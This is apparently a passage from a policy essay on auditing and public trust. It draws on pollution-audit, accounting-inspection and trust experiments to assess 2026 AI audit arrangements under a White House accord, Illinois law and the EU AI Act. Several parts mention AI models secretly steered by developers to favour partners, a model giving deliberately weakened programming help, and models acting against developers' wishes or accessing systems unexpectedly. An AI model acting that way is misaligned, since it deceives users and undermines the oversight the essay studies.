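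Plants with assigned auditors then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants'. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping those readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The effect on pollution is therefore less certain than the effect on honesty.

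Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned than at the plants that hired them. This makes it unlikely that the experiment just attracted more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped.

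The experiment measured honesty and pollution rather than public trust. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the old audit reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave them little more than a formal review. People in the trade also knew that an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, a warning sign that Enron's investors didn't have.

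Parts of the experiment would be hard to copy in AI audits. It could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, but few organisations can examine a frontier model. A second auditor also couldn't repeat the first one's checks two weeks later if the developer had changed the prompt, so the developer would have to keep logs and copies of each version.

Another way to test an auditor is to secretly change something and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which a monitor's employer does this. A regulator could do the same with AI auditors by giving them models with planted behaviours, as researchers already do to compare auditing tools. Publishing each auditor's success rate would then give customers a reason to believe some auditors more than others.

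### Whether investors noticed better oversight

After Enron, the United States still let companies choose and pay their auditors, but it began inspecting the auditors' work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed one another.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors gave company accounts more credence as a result. They reasoned that investors who doubt a company's reported profits won't respond much to them. When a company announces its annual earnings, the share price usually moves according to how far the figure differs from analysts' forecasts:

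R = a + bU.

R is the share's return over the three days around the announcement, beyond what market movements would explain, and U is the gap between actual and forecast earnings. The slope b measures how strongly investors react to a surprise of a given size, and it should rise if they find the accounts more credible.

The PCAOB began inspecting the four biggest American auditors in 2003 and the other large ones in 2004. Gipper and colleagues compared these auditors' clients with foreign companies that also traded on American exchanges but used auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. Relative to that group, the clients' share prices became almost 20% more responsive to earnings surprises, so a surprise that used to move a share price by 1% would move it by nearly 1.2%. The increase was about as large as the drops in responsiveness that followed major scandals.

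The study is good evidence that the inspections themselves mattered, although two of the three researchers had held posts at the PCAOB. Sarbanes-Oxley changed many other things at once, including companies' internal controls, but investors' reactions rose more among companies exempt from the main new rule on those controls. Investors might also have recovered from Enron anyway, but the rise was no greater among Andersen's former clients, where a recovery should have been strongest. Smaller auditors had their first inspections at different times over three years, and investors reacted more strongly once those inspections had begun. Gipper and colleagues later published the study in the *Review of Financial Studies*.

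For clients of the large auditors, the effect became statistically significant only after the PCAOB published its first inspection reports. This may be because investors need to see findings, not just hear that someone is checking. But the first full inspections followed soon afterwards, so the timing doesn't show whether the reports or the full inspections were responsible.

The researchers acknowledge that their test could succeed only if inspections changed something and investors judged the change fairly accurately. The result therefore suggests that people's beliefs about quality can follow real changes in quality. But investors lose money when they misjudge a company's accounts, and many study accounts for a living. Someone choosing a chatbot has less at stake and is unlikely to read an inspection report.

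Trust in inspections can also persist after the inspections become less reliable. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, credits inspections with substantially improving auditing, but raises the possibility that officials are now diluting the published findings for the largest and most politically influential firms. If so, a clean inspection report would be weaker evidence of good auditing than it used to be, and investors might take years to notice.

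### Offered and imposed controls

In *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (2005), the psychologists Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe tested whether it matters who proposes the monitoring. They gave Japanese students a story about a well-known fast-food company that had used chicken from Thailand during a bird flu outbreak. In one version, the company offered to let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect it on demand, and promised to close the operation if they found any deception. In another, it accepted the same terms after the government and consumer groups demanded them. In both versions, the committee found nothing wrong and disbanded. In a third, there was no committee, and the company only changed its supplier.

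The 307 students rated the company on five-point scales before and after reading.

| | Offered | Imposed | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief in its good intentions | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
| Change in belief in its competence | −0.12 | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| Intention to use it afterwards | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Offering inspections restored belief in the company's good intentions almost completely, while imposed monitoring did not significantly restore it. This gives some experimental support to Gillespie and Dietz's expectation that people give more credit for voluntary constraints. But students were equally willing to eat at the restaurant whether it had offered the inspections or been forced to accept them. One likely reason is that a clean inspection reassures people that the chicken is safe, even if it doesn't change their view of the management.

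A third experiment used real money. Each of 43 students could give up to 500 yen to a partner, who would leave the room, have the money tripled, and either return to share it or keep it all. The partner was secretly working for the researchers. Before leaving, the partner handed over a wallet and phone as a deposit, either by offering or because the experimenter had asked. Students gave about the same amount in both cases. The experimenter then claimed the deposit had been a mistake and restarted the game without it. Students now gave more to the partner who had offered the deposit and less to the one who had been asked for it. Imposed controls seem to help people rely on someone while the controls last, but people may learn little about the person being controlled.

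The companies in these stories had not lied to anyone. The fast-food chain had been unlucky with a supplier, and a piano maker in the first experiment had recalled a faulty product. A developer caught steering its model in secret would start from a worse position, and people might suspect that its offer to be monitored was another deception. Whether the company offered to be monitored or had monitoring imposed on it also made more difference to students who had liked the company beforehand, although for belief in the restaurant's intentions this was only marginally significant. Fewer people like AI developers to begin with, so developers have fewer people of this kind to win back.

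The offer was also as drastic as the local board's power to close the nuclear plant in Slovic's study. People might be less impressed by an auditor who can only write a report.

### Whether people trust an audited AI more

There is little direct evidence about AI. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about everyday and high-stakes uses of AI for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). A label showing that an AI had passed an audit raised trust and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews with 12 other people, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the AI worked. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) that about four in five people across 47 countries would be more willing to trust AI with assurances such as outside verification.

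These are statements about imagined products, and people had no way to tell a rigorous label from a worthless one. If any label raises trust, a developer with something to hide has good reason to buy the cheapest one. Neither study started with a deception. A better test would tell people that a developer had secretly steered its model, then vary who chose the auditor, who paid and what the auditor could examine.

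### The audits AI developers now face

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with the White House that includes outside audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The auditor has no deadline for finishing.

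The developers will choose their own auditors, as Enron did and as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that the accord names no auditors and is not legally binding. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce it.

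*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." Accounting firms policed each other in a similar way before Enron, but they could read one another's files, whereas an AI developer sees only the answers a competitor's model gives. Those answers are weak evidence about hidden steering.

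Some auditors want stricter rules for their own business. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai objected that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties and state what they did not examine. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

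Both stand to gain from rules that favour established firms. But evidence from Gujarat supports the worry about undercutting, since plants there paid auditors too little to cover the cost of the measurements. None of the accord's deadlines covers a minimum fee, repeat checks, a required level of access or a published report.

It is also unclear whether the public will see these audits as offered or imposed. The companies agreed to them voluntarily, but at the White House and under pressure over a series of security incidents. They have made no commitment comparable to the fast-food company's promise to close. To get the benefit of a voluntary offer, a developer would probably have to go further, for instance by letting someone else choose its auditor and publishing the full report.

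*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A developer won't be able to skip a year when it expects bad news. But Gujarat's audits were also annual, compulsory and done by outside firms, so those features alone don't guarantee honest reports. If developers in Illinois can choose, pay and replace their auditors, the law won't remove the main conflict of interest.

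The European Commission has the powers that most resemble the Gujarat reforms. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. The developer therefore can't choose or dismiss the evaluator. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate every model or publish its findings. Nakayachi and Watabe's results suggest that such imposed checks would make people more willing to use a model without improving their opinion of its developer.

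None of these arrangements clearly requires anyone to look for hidden steering. The accord, like OpenAI's reporting framework, mainly covers models that act against their developers' wishes. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could approve all of these controls without asking what the developer had told the model to do.

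The Illinois law resembles California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks such as AI helping people make weapons. Auditors under the Illinois law would therefore have little reason to check whether a chatbot favours its developer's partners. They might do so if the developer had promised in its published safety framework not to steer users in secret.

The European Commission has more scope to investigate. The AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban could cover secret steering on medical or financial questions, but probably not an assistant that recommends a slightly more expensive flight. It would also be hard to apply to weakened programming help, as in Claude Fable 5.
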